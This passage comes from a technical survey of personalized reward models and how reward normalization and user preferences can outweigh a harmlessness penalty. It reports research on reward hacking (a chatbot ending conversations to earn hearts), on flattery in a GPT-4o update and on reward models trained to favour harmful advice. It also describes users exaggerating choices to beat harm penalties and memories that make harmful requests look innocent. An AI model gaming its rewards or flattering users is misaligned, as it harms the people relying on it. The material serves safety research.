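A system that fits several weights per user can fit a user's answers perfectly even when the user has no consistent taste. With ten base rewards and ten answers, some set of weights will almost always predict every answer correctly. With 20 answers, the chance that such weights exist is still one half if the user picks at random, by a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965. Whenever some weights predict every answer correctly, scaling them up improves the fit further, and only regularization or early stopping limits their size.

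When Shenfeld and colleagues trained base rewards and user weights together, one or the other tended to become large, which hurt later performance. They trace this to an ambiguity in the product of the two. For example, multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing all the base rewards by ten leaves every personal reward unchanged. They therefore penalize large user weights, which made training more stable.

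This penalty does not by itself limit the personal rewards during joint training, because the base rewards can grow while the weights shrink. For a new user, the base rewards are fixed, so the same kind of penalty does limit the personal reward. The size of this effect depends on the penalty's strength and the number of answers, as the table above shows.

Even a moderate weight can produce a large gap on an unfamiliar response. Suppose a user has a weight of 3 for bluntness, and the responses in the user's training pairs differed by at most 1 on that base reward, so bluntness contributed a gap of at most 3. If the language model later writes a response that scores 4 points higher on bluntness than the alternative, the gap is 12. The user never judged anything so blunt and might dislike it, but the linear formula still adds 3 points of reward for each point of bluntness. Best-of-n and training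 both favor high-scoring responses, so they tend to select such cases.

Large gaps are also the hardest to measure. A user who makes an exception 1% of the time (a gap of 4.6) has a 37% chance of making none in 100 answers. For a user who makes one 0.1% of the time (a gap of 6.9), the chance is 90%. A hundred answers may therefore be too few to tell the two gaps apart, even though a penalty of 5 would outweigh only the smaller one.

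Lee and colleagues address sparse data by representing each user as a probability distribution over possible tastes. Their encoder turns each answer into a bell curve and combines the curves, giving more weight to the more certain answers. The combined curve narrows as the user gives more answers. The system then compares this distribution with a set of shared ones, each linked to a base reward, and gives more weight to the base rewards whose distributions are closer to the user's. This lets a user with few answers benefit from patterns learned from other people.

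Because these weights are non-negative and sum to one, a user's gap cannot exceed the largest gap that any single base reward assigns to the pair, but the base rewards' gaps have no fixed limit. Users with concentrated tastes tend to get larger gaps than users with mixed tastes. For example, if two base rewards have gaps of 6 and −6 for a pair, a user with all the weight on the first has a gap of 6, while a user who splits the weight evenly has a gap of 0.

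Lee and colleagues add a discount for uncertainty to the training loss. They replace the gap μ, which is the weighted average of the base rewards' gaps, with

μ / √(1 + π · v / 8)

Here π is the number 3.14…, and v is the weighted variance of those gaps. Suppose a user's weight is split equally between a base reward with a gap of 8 and one with a gap of 0. Then μ is 4, v is 16, and the discounted gap is about 1.5. In training, the model predicts that the user picks the favoured response 81% of the time.

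The final personal reward leaves out the discount, so the gap weighed against the harm penalty is still 4, the same as for a user who picks the response 98% of the time. The discount also depends on disagreement between the base rewards, which a lack of data does not necessarily produce. A user whose few answers put all the weight on one base reward gets no discount. The method may well predict choices better, but it does not reliably shrink rewards for users with little data.

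### Marked preference strength

Some datasets record how strongly people prefer one response to another. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* marked the better response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the developers coded as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared two ways of using m in the loss. The margin loss, −log σ(gap − m), subtracts m from the reward gap. The scaled loss, −m · log σ(gap), multiplies the loss by m, which is like repeating the pair m times.

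The scaled loss and the margin loss can both widen reward gaps. If a user prefers A nine times, always marking it "much better", and prefers B once, marking it "slightly better", the ordinary loss gives a gap of 2.2, the scaled loss 3.3 and the margin loss 5.1. Only the margin loss would let the preference outweigh a harm penalty of 4, although the user's answers are the same in all three cases.

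The margin loss also keeps pushing the scores apart when the model already ranks the two responses correctly. If annotators marked a response "much better" and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss and 0.31 for the ordinary one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues prefer the scaled loss, partly because it does not require the gap to be at least as large as the mark. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, their model trained from scratch with the scaled loss scored 92.7, against 91.5 with either of the other two. This shows that the marks contain useful information. But the benchmark counts only whether the better response gets the higher score, so a model with gaps ten times too large would score the same.

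Plain choices don't show how much somebody cares, and the strength ratings in this dataset don't measure it directly either. Annotators were instructed to use "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference, and "much better" for differences such as one answer being correct and the other wrong. A personalized system would need ratings based on how much the person cares about the difference.

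People also use such scales differently. Agreement between annotators on direction and strength was 0.49 at first, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after the developers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear preference. With a single user, there are no other people's ratings to compare against, so someone who habitually picks the strongest option would get a larger reward scale.

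A margin can also come from the model itself, without any measure of how strongly people feel. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for chatbots that play fictional or real characters. Its margin is the model's difficulty in predicting the text of the rejected response minus its difficulty in predicting the chosen one. Pairs on which the model's predictions already match the annotators' choices get larger margins, and training widens their gaps further. In the published formula, the difficulty is a sum over the words or word pieces in a response, so a long rejected response can raise the margin through its length alone. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement in ranking responses over the ordinary loss.

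### Users who exaggerate

People who know how a system uses their answers may overstate their preferences on purpose. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give an example in which labelers report how they would divide 100% between two answers. One labeler prefers the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others prefer the second by 80 to 20. The pooling rule takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescales the two shares to add up to 100%. Honest reports give a pooled result of 33 to 67. If the first labeler instead reports about 87 to 13, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is what that labeler wanted. In log-odds, the labeler has reported a preference of 1.9 when the true one is 0.4.

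*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest labeler can make an existing pooling method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy in the worst case. In the paper's example, the labeler overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, including the labeler, and this steers the choice on features that do matter. The paper also proves that, with k labelers, any method that never rewards dishonesty can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case.

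Both results concern one model for many people. A personal reward removes the conflict with other labelers, but the harm penalty gives the user a new reason to exaggerate. Suppose a user would honestly pick a harmful response 8 times out of 10. With ρ = 0.01, ten honest answers give a reward gap of about 1.4. If the user picks the harmful response all ten times, the gap is 5.2, which exceeds a penalty of 4. The user can do this without knowing anything about reward models, by choosing the same kind of response every time.

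In Park and colleagues' example, the labeler has a reason to stop at 87%, because a stronger claim would push the pooled result beyond their own view. A user who wants to outweigh a harm penalty has less reason to limit the strength of their claim, because under best-of-n with two candidates, every reward gap larger than the penalty has the same result.

The known remedies for dishonest labelers do not carry over easily to personal rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labelers' fitted reward parameters, which limits the influence of extreme reports. Replacing each user's parameters with a median over all users would remove the personalization. Park and colleagues charge each labeler for the loss their report causes the other labelers. A personal reward has no other labelers, so their formula sets the charge at zero, even if the model's response would harm somebody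 else.

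## What normalization does to the balance

Developers often rescale rewards before adding them, mostly to keep training stable. Rescaling can also change how much personal reward offsets one unit of harm. Without rescaling, that amount is λ, which was 4 in the diet example.

Suppose a developer divides user u's rewards by s_u and the harm cost by s_c. The harmful response then wins when

r_u(x, H) − r_u(x, S) > λ · (s_u / s_c) · (c(x, H) − c(x, S))

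In the user's original reward points, the price is now λ · s_u / s_c.

### Shifts and common constants

Centering subtracts a user's average reward from all of that user's rewards. Because this shifts every reward by the same amount, it doesn't change the differences between them or the size of the harmlessness penalty.

Dividing every user's rewards by the same constant raises the amount of personal reward, measured on the original scale, needed to offset one unit of harm. If the constant is 4, that amount rises from 4 to 16, as if the developer had set λ to 16 and made β four times larger. This can help if λ was too small overall, but it doesn't correct the differences in scale between users.

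Dividing the sum by a positive number also doesn't change how much personal reward is needed to offset a given harmlessness penalty, because the division scales both by the same factor. It only changes how much the total reward counts relative to the term that keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

### Dividing by each user's standard deviation

If one user's rewards are twelve times another's, their standard deviation is also twelve times as large, so dividing each user's rewards by their own standard deviation gives the two users identical rewards. In original points, the penalty becomes λ times the user's standard deviation. It therefore grows with the scale of the user's rewards, which seems to fix the imbalance.

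Personalization alone is also a reason to normalize rewards separately for different users. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) shows that pooling different users' rewards compares each user with the wrong average and spread. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep a running mean and standard deviation of past rewards for each cluster of similar users. On film-viewing histories, their model picked the right next film out of four 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the standard method. Their tests included no harm reward. They normalize the complete reward, so a penalty already inside it would keep the same weight relative to preferences within each cluster. That weight would change only if the developer subtracted the penalty after normalizing.

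The difficulty is with rare wishes. Suppose a user cares about one thing, which a share p of responses provides, and those responses score g points higher than the rest. The standard deviation of the rewards is then g · √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gap g by it gives

normalized gap = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

The original gap g has dropped out, and only the rarity of the wish matters.

| Share of responses that meet the wish | Normalized gap |
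|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 32 |

With λ = 4, the wish outweighs the penalty whenever fewer than about 6.7% of responses satisfy the wish. Developers have usually trained the reference policy to avoid harmful responses, so typically few of its responses satisfy a wish for harm.

In the diet example, where 1% of the reference policy's answers recommend a crash diet, normalization changes the three users' gaps from 1, 4 and 12 to 10 each. With β = 1, the optimized model then recommends the crash diet to each of them about 81% of the time. Without normalization, the user with the gap of 1 got that recommendation 0.05% of the time.

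Other preferences weaken the effect because they add to the standard deviation. Suppose each user also has an unrelated preference that half of all responses meet, with a gap of 2. The normalized gaps for the crash diet are then about 1.0, 3.7 and 7.7, so only the last exceeds the penalty. The formula gives the largest possible gap for a given p, and a user's gap comes close to it when their rewards depend almost entirely on one rare preference.

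The result also depends on which responses the developer uses to measure the standard deviation. If half of them are crash diets, perhaps because the developer wanted balanced comparisons, the normalized gap is 2 and the penalty still outweighs it. If the responses come from the reference policy, the normalized gap is 10.

Normalization would also cause a problem for users whose rewards are nearly flat, like a quarter of the users in Zhang and He's test on product reviews. Dividing their rewards by a tiny standard deviation would scale noise up to the size of a real preference.

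### Dividing by each user's range

Normalization divides each user's rewards by their range, which is the highest reward minus the lowest. The rewards for any two responses then differ by at most 1, however unusual the user's preference. With λ = 4, a fully harmful response always scores lower than a harmless one, and a preference can outweigh the penalty only when two responses' harm costs differ by less than 0.25.

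The table shows the crash diet's lead in total score for each of the three users, assuming they have no other preferences. A positive number means the user's preference overrides the harmlessness penalty.

| Normalization (λ = 4) | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or centering | −3 | 0 | 8 |
| All users' rewards divided by 4 | −3.75 | −3 | −1 |
| Divided by the user's standard deviation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
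| Divided by the user's range | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum divided by its own standard deviation | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The range is sensitive to outliers because two extreme responses determine it. If a user's everyday gaps are about 1 point but one bizarre response scores 20 points below the rest, dividing by the range shrinks the everyday gaps to about 0.05, and personalization nearly disappears. The measured range can also be too small, because the developer sees only a sample of responses. In the earlier example of bluntness, the training pairs had gaps of at most 3, but a later response had a gap of 12. Dividing by 3 leaves a gap of 4, which cancels the penalty. The guarantee therefore holds only if the developer also cuts off rewards outside the measured range, which bounds them.

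Economists and philosophers have studied both divisors as ways to add up different people's preferences. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that giving everyone's utility a range of the same length leads to a rule called relative utilitarianism. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) justifies normalizing on strategic grounds, because it stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead that equalizing the variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

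Giving people equal say makes sense when they share one decision. A personalized model makes a separate decision for each user, and the developer wants the harm penalty to take priority over the user's wishes, so the argument for equal variance doesn't apply here.

### Normalizing the sum within a group

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a normalization built in. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses. The developer scores them and computes an advantage for each one:

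A_j = (R_j − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first, so that R_j = r_u(x, y_j) − λ · c(x, y_j).

Normalization uses the same mean and standard deviation for every response in a group, so it doesn't change their order, and a unit of harm still offsets λ units of preference. But it does rescale the gaps between rewards. If 15 of 16 responses are moderate diets with equal rewards and one is a crash diet, the crash diet's advantage is 3.75 whether its reward is higher by 0.1 points or by 8. A user whose preference barely exceeds the penalty therefore pushes the model toward the crash diet as hard as one whose preference far exceeds it.

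The part of the sum that varies more within the group largely determines the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

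Suppose half the responses in a group are harmful and λ = 4, so the penalty has a standard deviation of 2. For a user whose personal rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty's correlation with the advantage is 0.97. If the rewards are twelve times as large, the correlation falls to 0.32, so the scale problem also affects the training signal.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, express the same fact as an effective weight, which is a part's nominal weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In their driving simulator, staying on the drivable area had a weight of 0.8 out of a total of 1. The trained model scored 0.64 on this rule when the sum was normalized and 0.77 when each part was normalized separately. It had scored 0.79 before this training. In a small grid world, the distortion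 instead strengthened two penalties. Their learned weights were low, but the penalties varied so much that their effective weights were high, and violations fell close to zero.

Variance may also explain why the larger penalty weights destabilized training in *TherapyGym*, which used GRPO. The penalty probably supplied most of the variance, so the ratings of therapeutic skill had little influence. The negative totals that the developers reported should not matter in themselves, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

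### Normalizing each reward separately

As a remedy, Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. Multiplying a reward by twelve now has no effect. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has the same correlation with the total advantage.

The first test of MO-GRPO was a simple choice among 50 options, each with three noisy scores whose standard deviations were about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less variable scores slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

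In a translation task, one reward measured accuracy and the other readability. When a Llama model translated from English to Japanese, GRPO raised the readability reward from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy reward from 0.65 to 0.60. Text without Japanese characters scored as highly readable, so the model learned to answer in English. In comparisons judged by a separate language model, the GRPO model's output beat the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO and 15% before training.

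Ichihara and colleagues then tried a large fixed penalty for outputs in the wrong language. The rate of such outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. An additive penalty can therefore work well under GRPO if it is large compared with the other rewards. In this experiment, the scale of those rewards was known.

Fixed scaling constants, measured once on older translation data, also prevented the problem. This suggests that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But other datasets had different statistics, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that this makes learning with fixed constants unstable.

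Ichihara and colleagues' third test set a quality reward that favours long answers against a reward for keeping to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both rewards almost unchanged from before training. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it also shows that giving rewards equal influence can prevent either from improving. They acknowledge that equal weights may be unsuitable when priorities differ, and give "safety vs. style" as an example.

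#### GDPO and its weights

Researchers at NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same method a few months later. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward k within the group and then take a weighted sum:

A_k,j = (r_k,j − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

A_j = w_1 · A_1,j + … + w_n · A_n,j

The last step normalizes A across the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the values of A in a stable range as developers add rewards.

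The GDPO paper's main concern is that GRPO loses information when it normalizes the summed rewards. For example, if two responses are scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, their totals could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 in both cases. Before normalizing across the batch, GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, where it scores higher on both rewards.

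When personal reward and harm are normalized separately in a group of two, a harmful response that the user prefers gets +0.71 for personal reward and −0.71 for harm, whatever the original gaps were. The safe response then wins if harm has a larger weight than personal reward. Larger groups need a larger harm weight. If harm scores are either 0 or 1 and the personal weight is 1, a harm weight above √(G/2) ranks every safe response above every harmful one in a group of G responses, for any user. For G = 16, this threshold is about 2.8. Separate normalization therefore solves the problem of differing user scales, at least for the order of responses within a group.

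Weights can have less effect on behaviour than developers expect, though. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or word pieces). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. On problems from a mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit was as follows:

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
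|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Before training the share was 85.6%, so even at the lowest weight the model still mostly kept to the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues explain that the model maximizes the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. They got more predictable results by granting the length reward only to correct answers, which is a form of gating.

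The arithmetic of GDPO's groups of 16 answers suggests a further reason. If half the answers in a group are correct, each correct one gets about +0.97 for correctness. If only one answer is too long, it gets −3.75 for length. With a length weight of 0.5, that becomes −1.88, so training discourages an answer that is correct but too long. With a weight of 0.25, it becomes −0.94, and the two signals nearly cancel.

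The same arithmetic favors a rare personal preference. Even with the weight on personal reward halved, a response that the user singles out still receives +1.88. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a related result for GRPO, where the weights affected when an auxiliary reward took over training but had little effect on where training ended up.

The GDPO experiments used mathematics, tool-use and coding tasks, none of which involved harm. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared GDPO with GRPO using one reward for usefulness and one for harmlessness. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. On prompts from a safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.62 for harmlessness with GDPO and 5.47 with GRPO, while a smaller Llama model scored 5.80 with GDPO and 5.85 with GRPO. These results give no sign that separate normalization reliably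 reduces harm. They also don't test strong personal preferences, because everyone shared the same usefulness reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also observed that conflicts between the two rewards persisted throughout training. In one version of their method, they discard every response whose advantage is positive on one reward and negative on the other. Training would then reinforce neither harmful responses that a user loves nor safe ones that the user dislikes.

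### Harm measured against the rest of the group

Separate normalization makes the harm signal depend on the other responses in the group. Suppose there are 16 responses with harm scores of 0 or 1, and a user prefers one harmful response and is indifferent among the others. That response gets a normalized personal reward of +3.75, and each of the others gets −0.25. The table shows GDPO's sums with equal weights, before the batch step.

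| Harmful responses out of 16 | Harm signal for each harmful response | Total for the favourite harmful response | Total for each safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.68 | 2.07 | 0.31 |
| 8 | −0.97 | 2.78 | 0.72 |
| 12 | −0.56 | 3.19 | 1.43 |
| 16 | 0 | 3.75 | – |

If only one of the 16 responses is harmful, it gets the full penalty of −3.75, which exactly cancels the user's preference. If half are harmful, the penalty is only −0.97, and training makes the user's favourite more likely. The harm weight would have to be about 3.9 to bring that response's total down to zero. If all 16 are harmful, they have the same harm score, so the penalty disappears at any weight, and the personal reward alone determines which harmful response the model learns to prefer.

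The harmlessness signal is therefore weakest on the prompts where the model is most often harmful. GRPO on the summed reward has the same problem, because subtracting the group mean removes a penalty that all responses in the group share. The problem is smaller when the model also writes safe responses often, since other groups will then contain both safe and harmful ones. Such mixed groups are rare on prompts that the model almost always answers harmfully.

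They are also rare when harm itself is rare. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, calculate how often a group contains both outcomes. If a response is harmful with probability p, the chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Under GDPO, a reward's total signal over a batch, measured as the sum of its squared advantages, is proportional to the share of groups in which that reward varies. The harm reward varies only in groups that contain both harmful and harmless responses. With groups of 16, that is about 15% of groups when 1% of responses are harmful, and also when 99% are. So at a harm rate of 1%, the harm signal is about 15% as large as that of a personal reward that varies in every group.

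Zheng and colleagues compensate by giving more weight to rewards that are rarely active. In this example, the weight on harm would be about 2.6. On mathematics problems with a length limit, their method brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 99% compliance in 50 to 56 training steps, compared with 142 for GDPO. They did not test it on harm, and it can't help in a group where every response is harmful. Their preferred version strengthens only positive advantages, so for harm it would slightly raise the advantages of the 15 safe responses and leave the harmful one's at −3.75.

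Relative scoring also discards the absolute level of harm, which a shared harm model is meant to supply. The refusal that a harm model wrongly scored at 0.364 would get −3.75 if grouped with 15 responses scored 0, and so would instructions for making a poison that were scored at 1. In a group of dangerous answers scored between 0.97 and 0.99, those nearest 0.97 get a positive harm signal.

A developer can avoid this by normalizing only the personal reward within the group and subtracting the harm penalty in its original units, without centering it. In a group of 16, no normalized reward can exceed 3.75, and no two can differ by more than √30, about 5.5. A penalty weight just above 5.5 therefore ranks every fully harmful response below every response with a harm score of 0, whatever the user's reward scale. Even if all 16 responses are fully harmful, each totals about −1.75 or less. GDPO's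 batch step would shift these totals, but they would still fall below the batch average as long as most other prompts drew safe responses. The mislabelled refusal would lose about 2 points at this weight, so the harm model's errors would still leave the user somewhat worse off.

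## What experiments show

No published study appears to have varied the scale of users' rewards under a fixed harm penalty and measured the resulting harm. The closest experiments varied the penalty weight but used the same reward for all users. Other experiments measured how personalization affects safety but did not include a harm penalty.

### Seven fixed weights and an adjusted one

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, on a helpfulness reward minus a fixed weight times a harm score. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 and compared each trained model's responses with the original model's.

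The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes, but the improvements were smaller than with Safe RLHF. That method raises the weight when the average harm score exceeds a limit and lowers it once the model meets the limit.

The range of usable weights was narrow compared with how much reward scales could differ between users. If the helpfulness reward were ten times as large, a weight of 1 would act like a weight of 0.1, which lies between the two values that were too low.

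Later work casts doubt on the conclusion that an adjusted weight is better. With a fixed penalty, Pandit and colleagues got far fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF did, and human evaluators preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons. The two groups also got conflicting results on harm models. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's raw output as the harm cost improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did, while Pandit and colleagues got their best results with a classifier. The quality of the harm model may therefore matter as much as whether the weight is fixed.

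Other successors changed the constraint instead of comparing weights again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* replaces the limit on average harm with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against harm as it generates text. Lin and Brown's weight tests and the GDPO experiments didn't vary users' reward scales either.

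Dai and colleagues also compared separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness with a single overall preference. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% on overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, likewise found that reward models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one. Users who train a personal reward model usually give overall preferences, so these results support taking the harmlessness penalty from a separate model.

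### A reward learned from users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward learned from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark a response with a heart and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict the probability of a heart and used its prediction as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They fixed the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

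| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | lower by about the same amount | 2.8% |

The rise in farewells is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason.

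A plausible cause of the loss of safety is that users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only marginally, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to correct the bias. Safety still fell at a weight of 0.1, and tripling the weight made little further difference. Han and colleagues explain that optimizing for hearts leaves less room to improve the other two scores.

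The experiment doesn't test whether a strong preference can outweigh the harmlessness penalty. All users shared one heart reward, and each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts, so no response gained enough from hearts to outweigh its own safety penalty. Training picked the best of four responses to each prompt, so multiplying all the heart scores by twelve would not have changed which response was picked. The model probably applied what it learned from ordinary prompts to dangerous ones.

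*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found a similar bias against refusals in a reward that predicts user satisfaction. Plain refusals and words of caution lowered the reward in all the test environments, and advice to see a professional lowered it in two. However, the model could raise its reward harmlessly, for example by asking the user a question. The paper concludes that such a reward permits harmful behaviour toward susceptible users but does not force it.

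There is similar evidence from a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case can't show how much the new reward contributed.

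### Safety losses in personalized reward models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured what happens to a reward model's safety when developers adapt it to individual users. They started with a model already trained for safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on three datasets:

- Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each based on an existing reward model.
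- TL;DR has five human annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts.
- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better response first on the safety part of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| One model for all users | 83% | 87% | 70% |
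| A separate model for each user | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| One model that receives the user's ID | 83% | 93% | 70% |

Much of the safety loss seems to come from fine-tuning on narrow preference data, whether or not the model is personalized. According to the paper's summary, personalization can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment", but the shared model, which had no personalization, was less safe than the separate models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points while the separate models lost 10. It also failed to learn the P-SOUPS users' preferences, predicting their choices only 49% of the time, no better than chance, because their tastes conflict.

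Even so, the separate models' error rate on P-SOUPS rose from 8% to 18% of safety pairs. In the misranked pairs, a harm penalty would have to overcome the personal reward. The scores don't measure the size of the reward gaps, so we can't tell from them how often it could. Dong and colleagues did not add a harm penalty or train a language model with these rewards.

The simulated users in P-SOUPS differed only in matters such as style, so the results say little about users who actually like harmful responses.

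### Harmful preferences that spread to other topics

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained reward models to score harmful advice above sound advice. They generated pairs of answers to requests for advice, one sound and the other plausible but harmful, and labelled the harmful answer as preferred. They fine-tuned two openly available reward models on 1,000 such pairs, either all about medicine or all about finance. They tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas, including law, sport and home repairs.

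Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86% of pairs from the other seven areas. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97%. The medically trained model scored the harmful answer higher in all the pairs about home safety but in only 55% of those about relationships.

On open-ended questions further from ordinary advice, the medically trained model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time and the financially trained one 37%. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, the model's score fell from 96 to 85 after medical training and to 90 after financial training, which would have been only a mild warning of this behavior.

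This suggests that a personalized reward model for a user who consistently picks reckless medical advice could also favour reckless financial advice. Training a separate model for each user seems most likely to cause this problem, because Puri and Prakash used the same kind of fine-tuning. A design with shared base rewards could also have it if one of those rewards measured something like boldness, since the user's weight on that reward would apply to every topic.

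The full effect required 1,000 perfectly consistent labels, far more data than most users provide. After ten training steps, or 160 pairs, the models trained on medicine and finance ranked the harmful answer higher in only 8% and 3% of test pairs, respectively.

The experiment separates the direction of a preference from its size. Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as preferred. The table shows the average margin by which the harmful answer outscored the sound one.

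| Llama-based reward model | Average gap in favour of the harmful answer | Harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −37.1 | 0% |
| Trained on politeness | −3.0 | 9.5% |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 2.6 | 88% |
| Trained on harmful financial advice | 3.6 | 98% |

Both kinds of training shrank the gaps more than tenfold, but only training on the harmful labels reversed the order in most pairs. With a penalty of 4, the average harmful answer would therefore still score below the harmless one. If a developer rescaled the rewards to their original size, the same preferences would easily outweigh the penalty.

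How much harm such a reward model would cause in practice is not yet known, because Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against it. They also trained language models directly on the same pairs, with weaker results. A Llama model trained with DPO assigned a higher likelihood to the harmful answer in 67 to 71% of pairs, up from 25% before training, but DPO training produced no misaligned answers in 800 responses to open-ended questions.

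### Memories that make a harmful request look innocent

Personalization can reduce safety even without a personal reward. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that draw on memories of earlier conversations. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, sends the same harmful requests to a language model with and without such memories. The memories come from ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans, and contain nothing harmful.

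Across five memory systems and five language models, adding memories raised the share of harmful responses by 16% to 244% relative to the same model without them. The smallest increase was from 23.1% to 26.8% with GPT-4o-mini, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models may behave differently.

Harm increased mainly when the memories and the request were about the same subject. Guo and colleagues conclude that a related memory provides an innocent explanation for the request, so the model misjudges the user's intent. Measurements inside one of the models support this. Its internal representations of harmful requests resembled those of other malicious requests until memories were added, which moved them toward those of harmless requests.

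In PS-Bench, the personalized model no longer treats the request as harmful, so it gives a harmful answer that the general model would refuse to give. This resembles a preference reward outweighing a harmlessness penalty, but the setup has no penalty whose weight could be raised.

Guo and colleagues had the assistant look for memories that might make a request seem legitimate, then added a reminder not to let those memories justify anything unsafe. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful responses by an average of 27% across three memory systems, to about the level without memories. The quality of personalization changed little in two of the systems but clearly fell in the third.

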